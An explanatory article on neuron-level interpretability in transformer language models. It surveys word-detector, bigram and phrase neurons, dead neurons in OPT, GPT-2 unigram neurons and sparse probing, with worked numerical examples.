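# Word-detector, bigram and concept neurons in language models

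## What a neuron is and what it means for a feature to be localised

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each candidate for what comes next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, a large share of which are the values of units called neurons. Some neurons take a high value on a single word, such as "weather", and stay near zero on nearly everything else. Others take a high value throughout a French paragraph or a file of Go code. Researchers have published catalogues of both kinds for about a decade, and these catalogues bear on the older question of whether a neural network stores a given piece of information in one unit or spreads it over many.

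Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the inspection of single units in language networks to 2015 and 2016, when researchers examined recurrent networks by hand and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. A recurrent network processes text one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In those studies, a neuron is one entry in that list. Most later catalogues concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where "neuron" has a narrower meaning.

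### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length depends on the model (2,560 in Google's Gemma 3 4B), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for the vector at each position and adds it to that vector, so the result at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

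Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones; without it, the vector at "security" could not reflect that the word before was "social". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself. In the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied, the MLPs hold about two thirds of all parameters, and the neurons are inside them. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the computation as

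MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual-stream vector after a rescaling step. The matrix W_in maps it to a longer vector, b_in shifts each entry by a fixed amount, and the function σ acts on each entry separately. W_out maps the result back to the length of the residual stream, and b_out adds a constant. The neurons are the entries of the longer vector after σ has acted. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons in total, and Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 in each of its 34 layers.

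For a single neuron, number j, the formula comes apart into two steps:

a_j = σ(w_in,j · x + b_j), and the neuron then adds a_j × w_out,j to the residual stream.

Every neuron has two vectors. Its input vector w_in,j, row j of W_in, determines what makes it fire, because the dot product w_in,j · x grows as x points more nearly along w_in,j. The neuron adds a_j times its output vector w_out,j, column j of W_out, to the stream, where a_j is its activation at that token. Suppose a neuron has an offset b_j of −4, and the dot product is 6 at the token "weather" and 1 at "table". Adding the offset gives 2 and −3. GPT-2's σ, a function called GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones almost to zero, so the activations are 1.95 and −0.004. The neuron therefore adds nearly twice its output vector to the stream at "weather" and practically nothing at "table".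 Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, relate this to looking up an entry in a memory, with the input vector as the key and the output vector as the stored value.

### Why single neurons are worth examining

There is no obvious reason for one entry of a long vector to mean anything. Without σ, an MLP would just be one matrix after another, and no set of axes for the hidden vector would be special. One could apply any rotation to the hidden vector, undo it in the second matrix, and get exactly the same outputs from entirely different "neurons".

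An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. The simplest example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). ReLU's effect therefore depends on the choice of axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for an axis of this sort. The residual stream has no privileged basis, which is why few researchers expect its individual entries to be meaningful.

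A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron represents, but it doesn't guarantee a clear answer, as Elhage and colleagues stress. Still, there is evidence that the neuron axes matter in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that preserves subject-verb agreement, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and not "is". The sets of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of entries from the MLP's output, which comes after W_out, where no elementwise function privileges the axes.

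### Gated neurons

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a variant, the gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the consequences. One dot product, g = w_gate · x, goes through the nonlinearity; the other, u = w_up · x, does not. The activation is their product:

a = σ(g) × u

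When g is well below zero, the gate is shut and the neuron contributes almost nothing. When g is large, the gate is open and u can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output vector at one token and subtract it just as strongly at another. An ungated GELU neuron can subtract its output vector only weakly, because its activation never falls much below zero.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue that each gated neuron is better treated as two, one per sign. When the gate is wide open, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g × u. The direction in x that increases this product fastest is u × w_gate + g × w_up. This is proportional to the sum w_up + w_gate if u is about equal to g, and to the difference w_up − w_gate if u is about −g. In the models examined, w_up and w_gate are nearly at right angles and similar in length,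 so their sum and difference are too. A neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations therefore correspond to different patterns in the residual stream, and in Gemma 3 4B the two are about equally common. Counting each sign separately, a layer with 10,240 neurons has 20,480 candidate detectors. A catalogue that lists only a gated neuron's highest activations misses the patterns behind its negative ones. GPT-2 and Pythia don't have this problem because their neurons have no gate.

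### Two meanings of "bigram neuron"

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, X followed by Y. Papers use the word for two different neuron behaviours, which the input and output vectors help to distinguish.

In one usage, a bigram neuron is a bigram detector, a neuron that fires on the pair XY in the text. For example, it might be active at "security" when the previous word is "social" but inactive at "security" in most sentences. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, count specialised neurons in this sense and find more of them in larger models. This definition covers only the neuron's input, not what it adds to the residual stream when it fires.

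In the other usage, the neuron fires on X and raises the probability that Y comes next. This usage draws on the bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current token alone. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives the examples of "Kedavra", which often follows "Avada" in texts about Harry Potter, and "network", which typically follows "neural". *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes how an MLP contributes to such bigrams at the token "pre", which may continue as "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer". Judged only by when it fires, a neuron that responds to "Avada" regardless of the preceding text is an ordinary word detector, and one has to look at its output vector to see the link to "Kedavra".

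The two claims need different tests. To test whether a neuron detects the bigram XY, researchers can compare its activation at Y after X with its activation at Y after other words. To test whether a neuron promotes Y, they can multiply its output vector by the model's final matrix to see which tokens' scores it raises, or silence the neuron and measure how far the probability of Y falls.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

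Researchers use the word "feature" for whatever a neuron is said to detect, but the term has no settled definition. Gurnee and colleagues, in the 2023 study, take it to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is French". Elhage and colleagues consider that definition but prefer to define a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Under their definition, every feature necessarily has its own neuron in some model, so only the first definition leaves open whether features sit in single neurons at all.

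Many neurons do not match any single feature. A polysemantic neuron fires for several features that have nothing evident in common, such as a fragment of a legal phrase and a chemical suffix. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behaviour with respect to each concept.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature an overlapping combination of neurons. For example, a hypothetical layer of ten neurons can represent ten features if each feature has its own neuron. If each feature instead activates its own pair of neurons, the layer can represent 45, the number of pairs that ten neurons can form. Each neuron then belongs to nine pairs and so fires for nine features. When features occur together, however, it can be unclear which ones are present. If neurons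 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all active, the features might be {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It causes few problems as long as each feature is rare, because two rare features seldom occur on the same token.

Superposition would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but finding polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature.

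Researchers train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activations using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once, hoping that each unit will match one feature. They train transcoders to predict an MLP's output from its input using the same kind of units, so that they can trace a computation through parts that are easier to interpret than neurons.

Neuroscience has older names for the same range of possibilities. In local coding, a single cell represents a stimulus, as with a cell that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. In sparse coding, a small subset of cells represents it, and in population coding, the activity of a whole region does. Gurnee and colleagues liken superposition to sparse coding.

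### Selective, readable, needed

How localised a feature is depends on the size of the smallest set of neurons that accounts for it in a given model and body of text. That set may be one neuron, a few, or a large part of a layer. "Accounts for" is ambiguous, because it may mean that the neurons are selective for the feature, that the feature can be read from them, or that the model needs them.

A neuron is selective if it fires for the feature and for nothing else. Precision and recall measure how close it comes to this. Suppose "weather" occurs 950 times in a sample of text, and a neuron fires on 900 of those occurrences and on 100 other tokens. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are correct, 900/1,000 or 0.90. Recall is the share of the occurrences on which it fires, 900/950 or about 0.95. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here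 is about 0.92.

The errors are as informative as the scores. If the 100 stray firings fall on "climate" and "forecast", the neuron may respond to something broader than the word. If they fall on semicolons and a Polish surname, it is polysemantic. If the 50 misses all come from phrases like "weather the storm", the neuron detects only the noun. More generally, Gurnee and colleagues take low precision with high recall to suggest a polysemantic neuron or a more general feature, and high precision with low recall to suggest a more specific feature.

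Both numbers depend on choices that a catalogue entry may not show. Precision depends on the sample. If the same 950 occurrences of "weather" appear among ten times as much other text, the stray firings rise from 100 to about 1,000 and precision drops to 900/1,900, or 0.47, while recall is unchanged. Both numbers also depend on what counts as firing. Some studies count any activation above zero, others only the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a judge, itself a language model, ten excerpts for each of two neurons and asked which neuron a further excerpt belonged to. With excerpts from the neurons' highest activations, the judge did about as well as it did with transcoder units. With excerpts from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse on neurons, so a neuron can look selective at its highest activations and polysemantic at lower ones.

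A feature is readable from one or a few neurons if a simple classifier can detect it from their activations alone. Sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons, test for this. Readability is a weaker condition than selectivity, because a classifier can subtract one neuron's activation from another's to cancel firing unrelated to the feature.

A neuron is needed if the model's behaviour depends on it. The standard test is to ablate the neuron, fixing its activation at zero or at its average over some text, and measure what the model loses. Arora and colleagues use two measures for sets of neurons, both on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every candidate unit ablated scores 0. Faithfulness is the score when everything outside the set is ablated, and completeness is the score when the set is ablated. An ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and a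 completeness of 0. Ablating a set with high faithfulness may still leave the model largely unharmed if other neurons perform the same function.

A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another, as an invented example shows. Neuron A fires only on "weather", but a dozen other neurons in its layer also fire there and add nearly the same vector. A is selective, and the word is readable from it, yet ablating A alone changes almost no prediction. Neuron B activates at 2 on "weather" and 6 on closing brackets, so it is not selective, and no single cut-off on B picks out "weather" without the brackets. Neuron C activates at 0 on "weather" and 6 on closing brackets. The difference B − C is therefore 2 on "weather" and 0 on brackets, which makes the word perfectly readable from the pair. If B is also the only neuron that raises the probability of "forecast" after "weather", the model needs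 B for that prediction even though B is not selective.

In real networks too, the units from which a feature can be read only partly overlap with the units the model needs. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 entries of word vectors in multilingual BERT, an earlier transformer, by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and tense. (These are entries of the layer's output, not MLP neurons strictly speaking.) They produced two rankings with trained classifiers and a third by comparing average activations. The third ranking was not the best guide to where an attribute could be read, but altering the entries it picked had more effect on the model's predictions.

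Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found a wider gap in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons for which GPT-4 had written explanations that scored very highly on its own test. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test strings that its explanation covered, and only 50% of the strings on which it fired fitted the explanation. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall because it treats the explanation as a predictor of the neuron; treating the neuron as the detector swaps the names.) They also tested whether the neurons had the causal effects that their explanations implied. For a neuron that supposedly represented years, they could give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with the one it had taken on a different year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They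 found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. The test is severe because a single neuron has to change the whole answer, so a neuron that supplied a tenth of the signal would fail, as would one that supplied none.

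## Neurons that detect single words

Selectivity is the easiest of the three senses of "localised" to check across a whole model, because it needs only a record of when each neuron fires. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis collected such records for OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022, and searched them for word detectors. They studied models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, loading one layer at a time so that even the largest would run on a single graphics processor.

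OPT's MLPs use ReLU, so an activation is either positive or exactly zero. A neuron therefore counts as firing wherever its activation is positive, with no need to choose a cut-off. The search covered over 5 million tokens of text from Wikipedia, Reddit, the technology forum Hacker News, a collection of mathematics problems and public code.

### The detection rule

The researchers first selected neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of firings. For each of these neurons, they then listed every token on which it fired in at least 95% of the token's occurrences. They classified the neuron as a detector if the listed tokens together accounted for at least 95% of its firings. They excluded the special token that marks the beginning of a text, because it accounts for most of the firings of many neurons.

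Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times: 700 times on "weather" with a leading space, 200 on "Weather" with a leading space, 60 on "weather" without one, and 40 on other tokens. The first three tokens account for 96% of the firings, so the neuron passes the first step. If those tokens occur 710, 205 and 62 times, the neuron fires on more than 95% of the occurrences of each and qualifies. But if "weather" without a space occurs 100 times, the neuron fires on only 60% of those occurrences, so that token is excluded. The other two account for only 90% of the firings, so the neuron fails.

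The rule requires a precision of 0.95 for the group of tokens as a whole and a recall of 0.95 for each token in it. The limit of five applies only to the tokens that account for most of the firings, so the group can grow beyond five when rare spellings are added afterwards.

### Detectors and dead neurons in OPT

The 66-billion-parameter model, OPT-66B, has 5,351 detectors, and the smaller models have fewer. OPT-66B has 64 layers of 36,864 neurons each, or 2,359,296 neurons in total, so the detectors are 0.23% of its neurons. The search concentrated on the lower half of each model. If all of OPT-66B's detectors are there, they make up 0.45% of the neurons in that half.

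Most detectors respond to several forms of one word, which may differ in capitalization, inflection or whether a space comes first. OPT's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token, so "weather" at the start of a line and "weather" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens, and the model has to learn that they represent the same word.

No layer of the 66B model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. Each layer's detectors mostly respond to tokens that no lower layer covers. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the layers handling different parts of the vocabulary in parallel. In the smaller models, the number of detectors per layer rises and then falls with depth, whereas models of 13 billion parameters and more have many detectors even in the first layer.

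Many other neurons in the lower half of the network never fired. To look for these "dead" neurons, the researchers enlarged the sample to over 20 million tokens, adding European Parliament proceedings, court opinions, medical abstracts and programming questions. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, while the upper half had almost none. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often. In the same data, the researchers also found positional neurons, which respond to a token's place in the text regardless of what the token is, and so detect neither words nor concepts.

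The paper's abstract describes "many" of the living neurons in the lower layers as detectors of tokens or longer sequences, but the proportion that detect single words under the strict rule is modest. A layer that is 70% dead still has about 11,000 living neurons. If the 5,351 detectors were spread evenly over the 32 layers, there would be 167 per layer, or 1.5% of the living neurons in such a layer. The detectors may not be spread evenly, but even in a layer with several times that number, most living neurons would not be single-word detectors.

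### Erasing the word that was just read

The catalogue also describes what a detector adds to the residual stream. Voita and colleagues multiplied each detector's output vector by the model's final matrix, which gives a number for each token. They then looked at the tokens whose scores the neuron raises most (the largest positive numbers) and lowers most (the most negative numbers).

Neuron 34,220 in layer 5 of the 66B model fires on four tokens, "weather" and "Weather", each with and without a leading space. The tokens it promotes most are "patterns" (0.11), "conditions" and "pattern" (0.10 each), "condition" (0.08) and "proof" (0.07). All five are plausible continuations ("proof" completes "weatherproof"). Three of the neuron's four trigger tokens have values of −0.07, and only two unrelated word fragments, "bart" and "antry", are lower, at −0.08.

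Neuron 23,921 in layer 10 fires on seven tokens, including "school", "Schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool". It promotes "girl" (0.10) and "boy", "House" and "district" (0.09 each). The seven tokens it suppresses most are all forms of "school", with values from −0.12 to −0.15. Another neuron in the same layer fires on forms of "he", "him" and "himself", but it most strongly suppresses forms of "his", which is not among its triggers. A neuron can therefore suppress tokens related to its triggers rather than the triggers themselves.

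For over 80% of the detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. If output vectors were unrelated to triggers, one would expect this for roughly half. However, this figure counts any output vector that points away from the triggers, even slightly, and many detectors suppress their triggers less strongly than the "school" neuron does.

Removing the current word from the vector at its position can help a model predict the next one. That vector starts as the embedding of the token just read, which is the vector that represents that token, and must end as a prediction of the next token. OPT uses the same embeddings to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. Any part of the embedding of "weather" that remains at the end therefore raises the score for predicting "weather" again, although words seldom follow themselves.

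Suppose the leftover embedding gives "weather" a score of 1.0 and "conditions" a score of 0.3. If the "weather" neuron has an activation of 5, it changes the first score by 5 × −0.07 and the second by 5 × 0.10. The scores become 0.65 and 0.8, and "conditions" moves ahead. (The starting scores and the activation are invented, and the sum ignores rescaling and everything that later layers do.)

The OPT detectors suggest that the model subtracts the current word from the stream directly, as well as outweighing it with later additions. Earlier research had mostly looked at the tokens that a neuron promotes, which could explain only the outweighing. The evidence for subtraction comes from weights alone. Voita and colleagues did not silence the detectors to see whether OPT then repeated itself, and any of the 59 layers after layer 5 could restore what a neuron in that layer removed.

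The published version of *Neurons in Large Language Models*, from 2024, cites the work of Gurnee and colleagues on GPT-2 as confirmation that other models suppress concepts too, but the findings match only loosely. The suppression neurons in that study are near the end of the network and lower the scores of words that might come next, such as years, whereas an OPT detector lowers the score of the word just read. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons in the first quarter of the network whose output vectors point almost opposite to their input vectors, as one would expect of neurons that remove what they detect. But those neurons fire on a very large share of tokens, while word detectors fire rarely.

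### Unigram and letter neurons in GPT-2

In the same 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues found word detectors by a different method. They started with neurons that reappear when researchers retrain GPT-2 from a different random start, then examined what each one responds to. The most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires on one particular word or word fragment and almost nothing else.

GPT-2's activation function, GELU, hardly ever gives an exact zero, so the OPT definition of firing does not carry over. The researchers instead wrote several hundred automatic yes-or-no tests for tokens, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation each test explains:

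score = 1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | y = 0) + β Var(v | y = 1)] / Var(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 at tokens that meet the test and 0 elsewhere, and β is the share of tokens that meet it. A neuron with an activation of 3 on "an", which makes up 1% of some text, and 0 everywhere else scores 1, because knowing whether the token is "an" removes all the variation in its activation. If the neuron also reaches 3 on an unrelated 1% of tokens, the score drops to about 0.5. The OPT rule would reject the neuron in the second case. The score also depends on the size of activations, so weak activations on unrelated tokens lower it only slightly.

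Unigram neurons in GPT-2 medium are mostly in the first two of its 24 layers, and many have near-duplicates, other neurons in the same model that fire for the same word. These duplicates often respond differently to variants of the word. A common word such as "on" has four tokens, one for each combination of capitalization and leading space. A token can also be part of a longer word, as when "an" begins "anagram" or appears in the middle of "Gigantism" instead of standing alone. Gurnee and colleagues plotted activations separately for these cases and found groups of neurons that fire for the same token but respond differently depending on where it appears, which makes the feature each one detects narrower than the word.

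One neuron with an output vector twice as long could replace two duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues consider several explanations for the duplicates. Training penalises the squares of the weights, which favours splitting an output across neurons, because two output vectors of length 1 incur a penalty of 1 + 1 while a single one of length 2 incurs a penalty of 4. The extra neurons might also be left over from earlier in training. Or the duplicates might respond to the same common word but each to different rare features as well. Or each might make different errors, so that the group is more reliable than any one neuron. The researchers compared the weights directly and found very few literal copies, which they take as support for the last two explanations. If the duplicates do differ on rare features, a neuron that looks like a clean word detector on common text is actually polysemantic.

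The researchers interpret unigram neurons as together forming an "extended" embedding. GPT-2 medium has 50,257 tokens but only 1,024 numbers to represent each one. The 4,096 neurons in its first MLP can recognise a token and add information that its embedding lacks.

A first-layer neuron that fires on exactly one token and always adds the same vector seems redundant, because training could have put that vector into the token's embedding. One possible reason for using a neuron instead is that GPT-2, like OPT, also uses its embeddings to score output tokens. Changing the embedding of "on" would therefore change when the model predicts "on", whereas a neuron can adjust the model's representation of a word it has read without that side effect. Neurons that fire on a word only in some positions are not redundant in this way, because a fixed embedding cannot depend on the neighbouring tokens.

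Alphabet neurons, a subclass of unigram neurons, respond to letters. Each fires most strongly on tokens that consist of one letter, and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons for 18 of the 26 English letters, with near-duplicates for several of them. The other eight letters may have neurons too, since the count includes only those that recur closely enough across training runs. A language model receives "apple" as a single token that doesn't show its first letter, so a neuron that fires on unrelated words such as "apple", "arm" and "ask" must reflect something about spelling that the model learned from text.

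Some later evidence suggests that the first layer's recurring neurons matter. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five training runs of GPT-2 small on 5 million tokens and silenced the recurring neurons one layer at a time. This harmed the model's predictions far more in the first layer than in deeper ones, while silencing the non-recurring neurons had little effect in any layer. Unigram neurons are most common in the first two layers of GPT-2 medium, but Nandan and colleagues did not separate neurons by type, so the damage could come from other neurons in the same layer.

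### What the counts leave out and depend on

The OPT rule is strict, and neurons can fail it for different reasons. A neuron that detects only the noun "weather" fails on recall, although it may be the more useful detector. This may be common. In the largest OPT models, five tokens or fewer account for 95% of the firings of a substantial proportion of living lower-layer neurons, and the second and third steps of the rule evidently exclude many of these neurons. A neuron that activates at 8 on "weather" and 0.01 on various other words can fail on precision, because the rule counts every activation above zero equally. The rule also misses words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, though Voita and colleagues ran a similar search for sequences of three tokens.

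A model can represent a word without having a detector for it. About four fifths of the tokens in OPT's vocabulary have no detector in the 66B model, but the model still processes and generates them. Their embeddings distinguish them, and combinations of neurons may too.

A larger sample would probably add some detectors to the catalogue and remove others. Five million tokens over a vocabulary of about 50,000 comes to an average of 100 occurrences per token, but common words take up most of any text, so many tokens occur only a handful of times. If a token occurs fewer than 20 times, a single miss takes the neuron below 95%. A few occurrences also give few chances to see an exception, and a neuron can look perfectly selective because its other triggers never appeared in the sample.

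The same uncertainty applies to dead neurons. A neuron that responds to a pattern found once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of never activating in a sample of 20 million. Voita and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such neurons would still fit their view that models have neurons dedicated to specific features. Dead neurons may also have a simpler explanation. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in another ReLU language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, a large fraction of the neurons have input vectors less than a thousandth of the average length. Hardly any input could change such a neuron's activation, so the absence of a rare word does not explain its silence. ReLU makes this outcome likely because a neuron whose input is negative on all the training text receives no training signal that could make it active again.

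OPT's 350-million-parameter model has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not tied to small sets of tokens as those in the other OPT models are. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the 125M and 1.3B models both follow the general pattern. One proposed explanation is that the 350M model rescales its vectors after each attention and MLP block, while the others do so before. With only one model of this kind, other causes remain possible, but the exception suggests that not every language model develops word detectors.

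### Newer models

*Prox* (2026) notes that gated MLPs, most often with a smooth function called SiLU, have largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU MLPs in current models. Exact zeros are rare in these gated models, so anyone repeating the OPT search on them would have to choose a cut-off for firing and treat positive and negative activations separately. One exception to this trend is Nemotron-H-8B, which applies ReLU and then squares the result. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of its activations are exactly zero, so the OPT rule could be applied to it unchanged.

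Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, did a partial recount of dead neurons, covering the first, middle and last layers of several models on five datasets of questions, comments and film reviews. They counted a neuron as dead if its activation was always zero or, in models without ReLU, always between −0.1 and 0.1. They were studying the effects of storing weights with less precision, which barely changed how many neurons were dead. At the original precision, the shares of dead neurons were as follows.

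| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Dead neurons are not peculiar to ReLU, since Phi-2 has nearly as many in its first layer as OPT does. The gap between Phi-2 and the gated models is harder to interpret, because the same cut-off is stricter for SiLU. GELU's output stays within 0.1 of zero for any input below about −1.5, but SiLU's does so only below about −3.5. A neuron whose input is always −2 would therefore count as dead in Phi-2 and alive in Llama. The number of inactive neurons also depends on training. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes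 models trained with a penalty on activations. At the recommended setting, more than 30% of their neurons stay inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. The OPT sample was about twenty times larger, so some of these neurons would presumably fire on more text.

Trigger suppression may also look different in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of input and output vectors in 12 gated models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and Yi families. In the early-middle layers of all 12, the typical neuron adds something similar to what it detects. Neurons that subtract what they detect are most common in the last layers, where they might remove information irrelevant to the next prediction. In OPT, by contrast, the neurons that suppress their triggers are in the lower half of the layers.

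The comparison is indirect, as Gerstner and Schütze note, because the OPT result comes from recorded activations and theirs from weights alone. It also concerns typical neurons in each layer, so if word detectors are as rare in Llama as in OPT, a few thousand of them could erase their triggers in the early layers without changing the median.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the count of word detectors. It counts token-detecting units in GPT-2 and in several sizes of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. In GPT-2, most of the tokens that have a detector have one in the first layer, which agrees with the early position of unigram neurons. In larger Mamba models, detectors for new tokens keep appearing through the middle layers, somewhat as they do in the large OPT models.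 But the units are entries of a weighted sum of hidden states, not MLP neurons, and a unit counts as a detector if it is consistently high for some token, even if it is also active for others. These counts and the figure of 5,351 therefore measure different things.

*Flash Interpretability* (2025) examines all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a gated model, using their weights rather than their activations. Multiplying the neurons' input weights by the final matrix picks out neuron 1,442 in layer 26 for "dog" and neuron 313 in layer 32 for "California". The first also matches "puppy" and words for "dog" in other languages, and the second also matches "Sacramento" and "LA", so neither is tied to the forms of one word. Both are near the end of the 32-layer network, where the residual stream largely reflects the next token. They may therefore respond when "dog" or "California" is a likely next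 word, whereas OPT's detectors respond once the word has appeared. Recording their activations before, at and after each occurrence of the word would show whether they respond to the predicted word or the one that has appeared.

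## Neurons that respond to word pairs and longer phrases

A word detector needs only the current token, but many units of meaning span several. "Social security" refers to a system of state benefits, but neither word does so alone. Tokenizers also split some words into several tokens. In Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, "Harvard" is one token when it follows a space and two tokens, "Har" and "vard", when it doesn't. The vector at "vard" starts as the embedding of a fragment, and only the previous token shows that the fragment completes the name of a university.

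Researchers call this joining of tokens detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", a word their model received as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian".

An MLP processes each position separately, so attention must first carry information about "Har" to the position of "vard". A neuron can then respond to the combination if its input vector points partly along the direction that encodes this information and partly along the embedding of "vard". For example, if each contributes 4 to the dot product and the neuron's offset is −6, the total is 2 when both are present, and GELU gives an activation of about 1.95. When only one is present, the total is −2 and the activation is about −0.05.

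Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured this division of labour in Llama 2 7B. They collected 8,933 words that have their own token and gave the model each word both whole and split into two pieces. Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector of the whole word. "Po" plus "or" ends up close to "poor", with a cosine similarity of 0.91, while "err" plus "or" reaches only 0.48 with "error". Such failures affect the model's predictions. After "advance" plus "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word.

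"Poor" and "error" share their second piece, so any difference at that position must come from attention. The researchers took about 6,400 such pairs and copied the attention output at the second piece from the successful run into the failed one. In the second of the model's 32 layers, this alone moved the failed run 53% of the way to the other word. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the run only 1% of the way, while copying the MLP output moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, always within the first third of the layers.

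Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the output of the second layer's MLP by factors from 0 to 4. The similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at normal strength, then fell. Because there was no threshold, they reject the idea that the MLP looks up each word as a separate entry. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) favours something close to that idea, an inner lexicon in the MLP layers with more entries than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Neither result shows what individual neurons do, and the scaling experiment is weak evidence against a lookup. It scaled the output after the neurons had fired, so the similarity would rise just as smoothly if the MLP had looked up the vector.

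### Sparse probing

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to search for phrase neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Sparse probing starts with a feature and looks for neurons whose activations indicate its presence, whereas the OPT search for word detectors started with each neuron and recorded what made it fire.

The researchers collect tokens that have the feature (positives) and tokens that lack it (negatives), and record the activations of one layer on all of them. The simplest version then gives each neuron j a score:

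s_j = (mean activation on positives) − (mean activation on negatives)

It keeps the k neurons with the highest scores and trains a logistic regression on them, which assigns each neuron a weight and sets a cut-off for the weighted sum. With k = 1, the probe is a cut-off on one neuron. The researchers measure the probe's F1 score on text it was not trained on, and repeat the procedure for every layer and several values of k.

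Ranking neurons one at a time is a shortcut, since the two best neurons may not form the best pair. Trying every combination is rarely possible. A layer of Pythia 410M has 4,096 neurons, which form 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the shortcut with slower methods, including an exact search for the provably best set of k neurons when k is small. Averaged over more than 100 features and all seven models, using the best layer each time, the shortcut scored 0.83 at k = 1 and 0.89 at k = 8, and took about 0.3 seconds. The exact search, which was limited to one minute, scored 0.83 and 0.90 and took 53 seconds on average.

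As a baseline, a single randomly chosen neuron scored 0.57 on average, and eight together scored 0.76. Much of the information can therefore be read from neurons that nobody would call detectors, so a moderately good probe is not evidence that its neurons are specially related to the feature.

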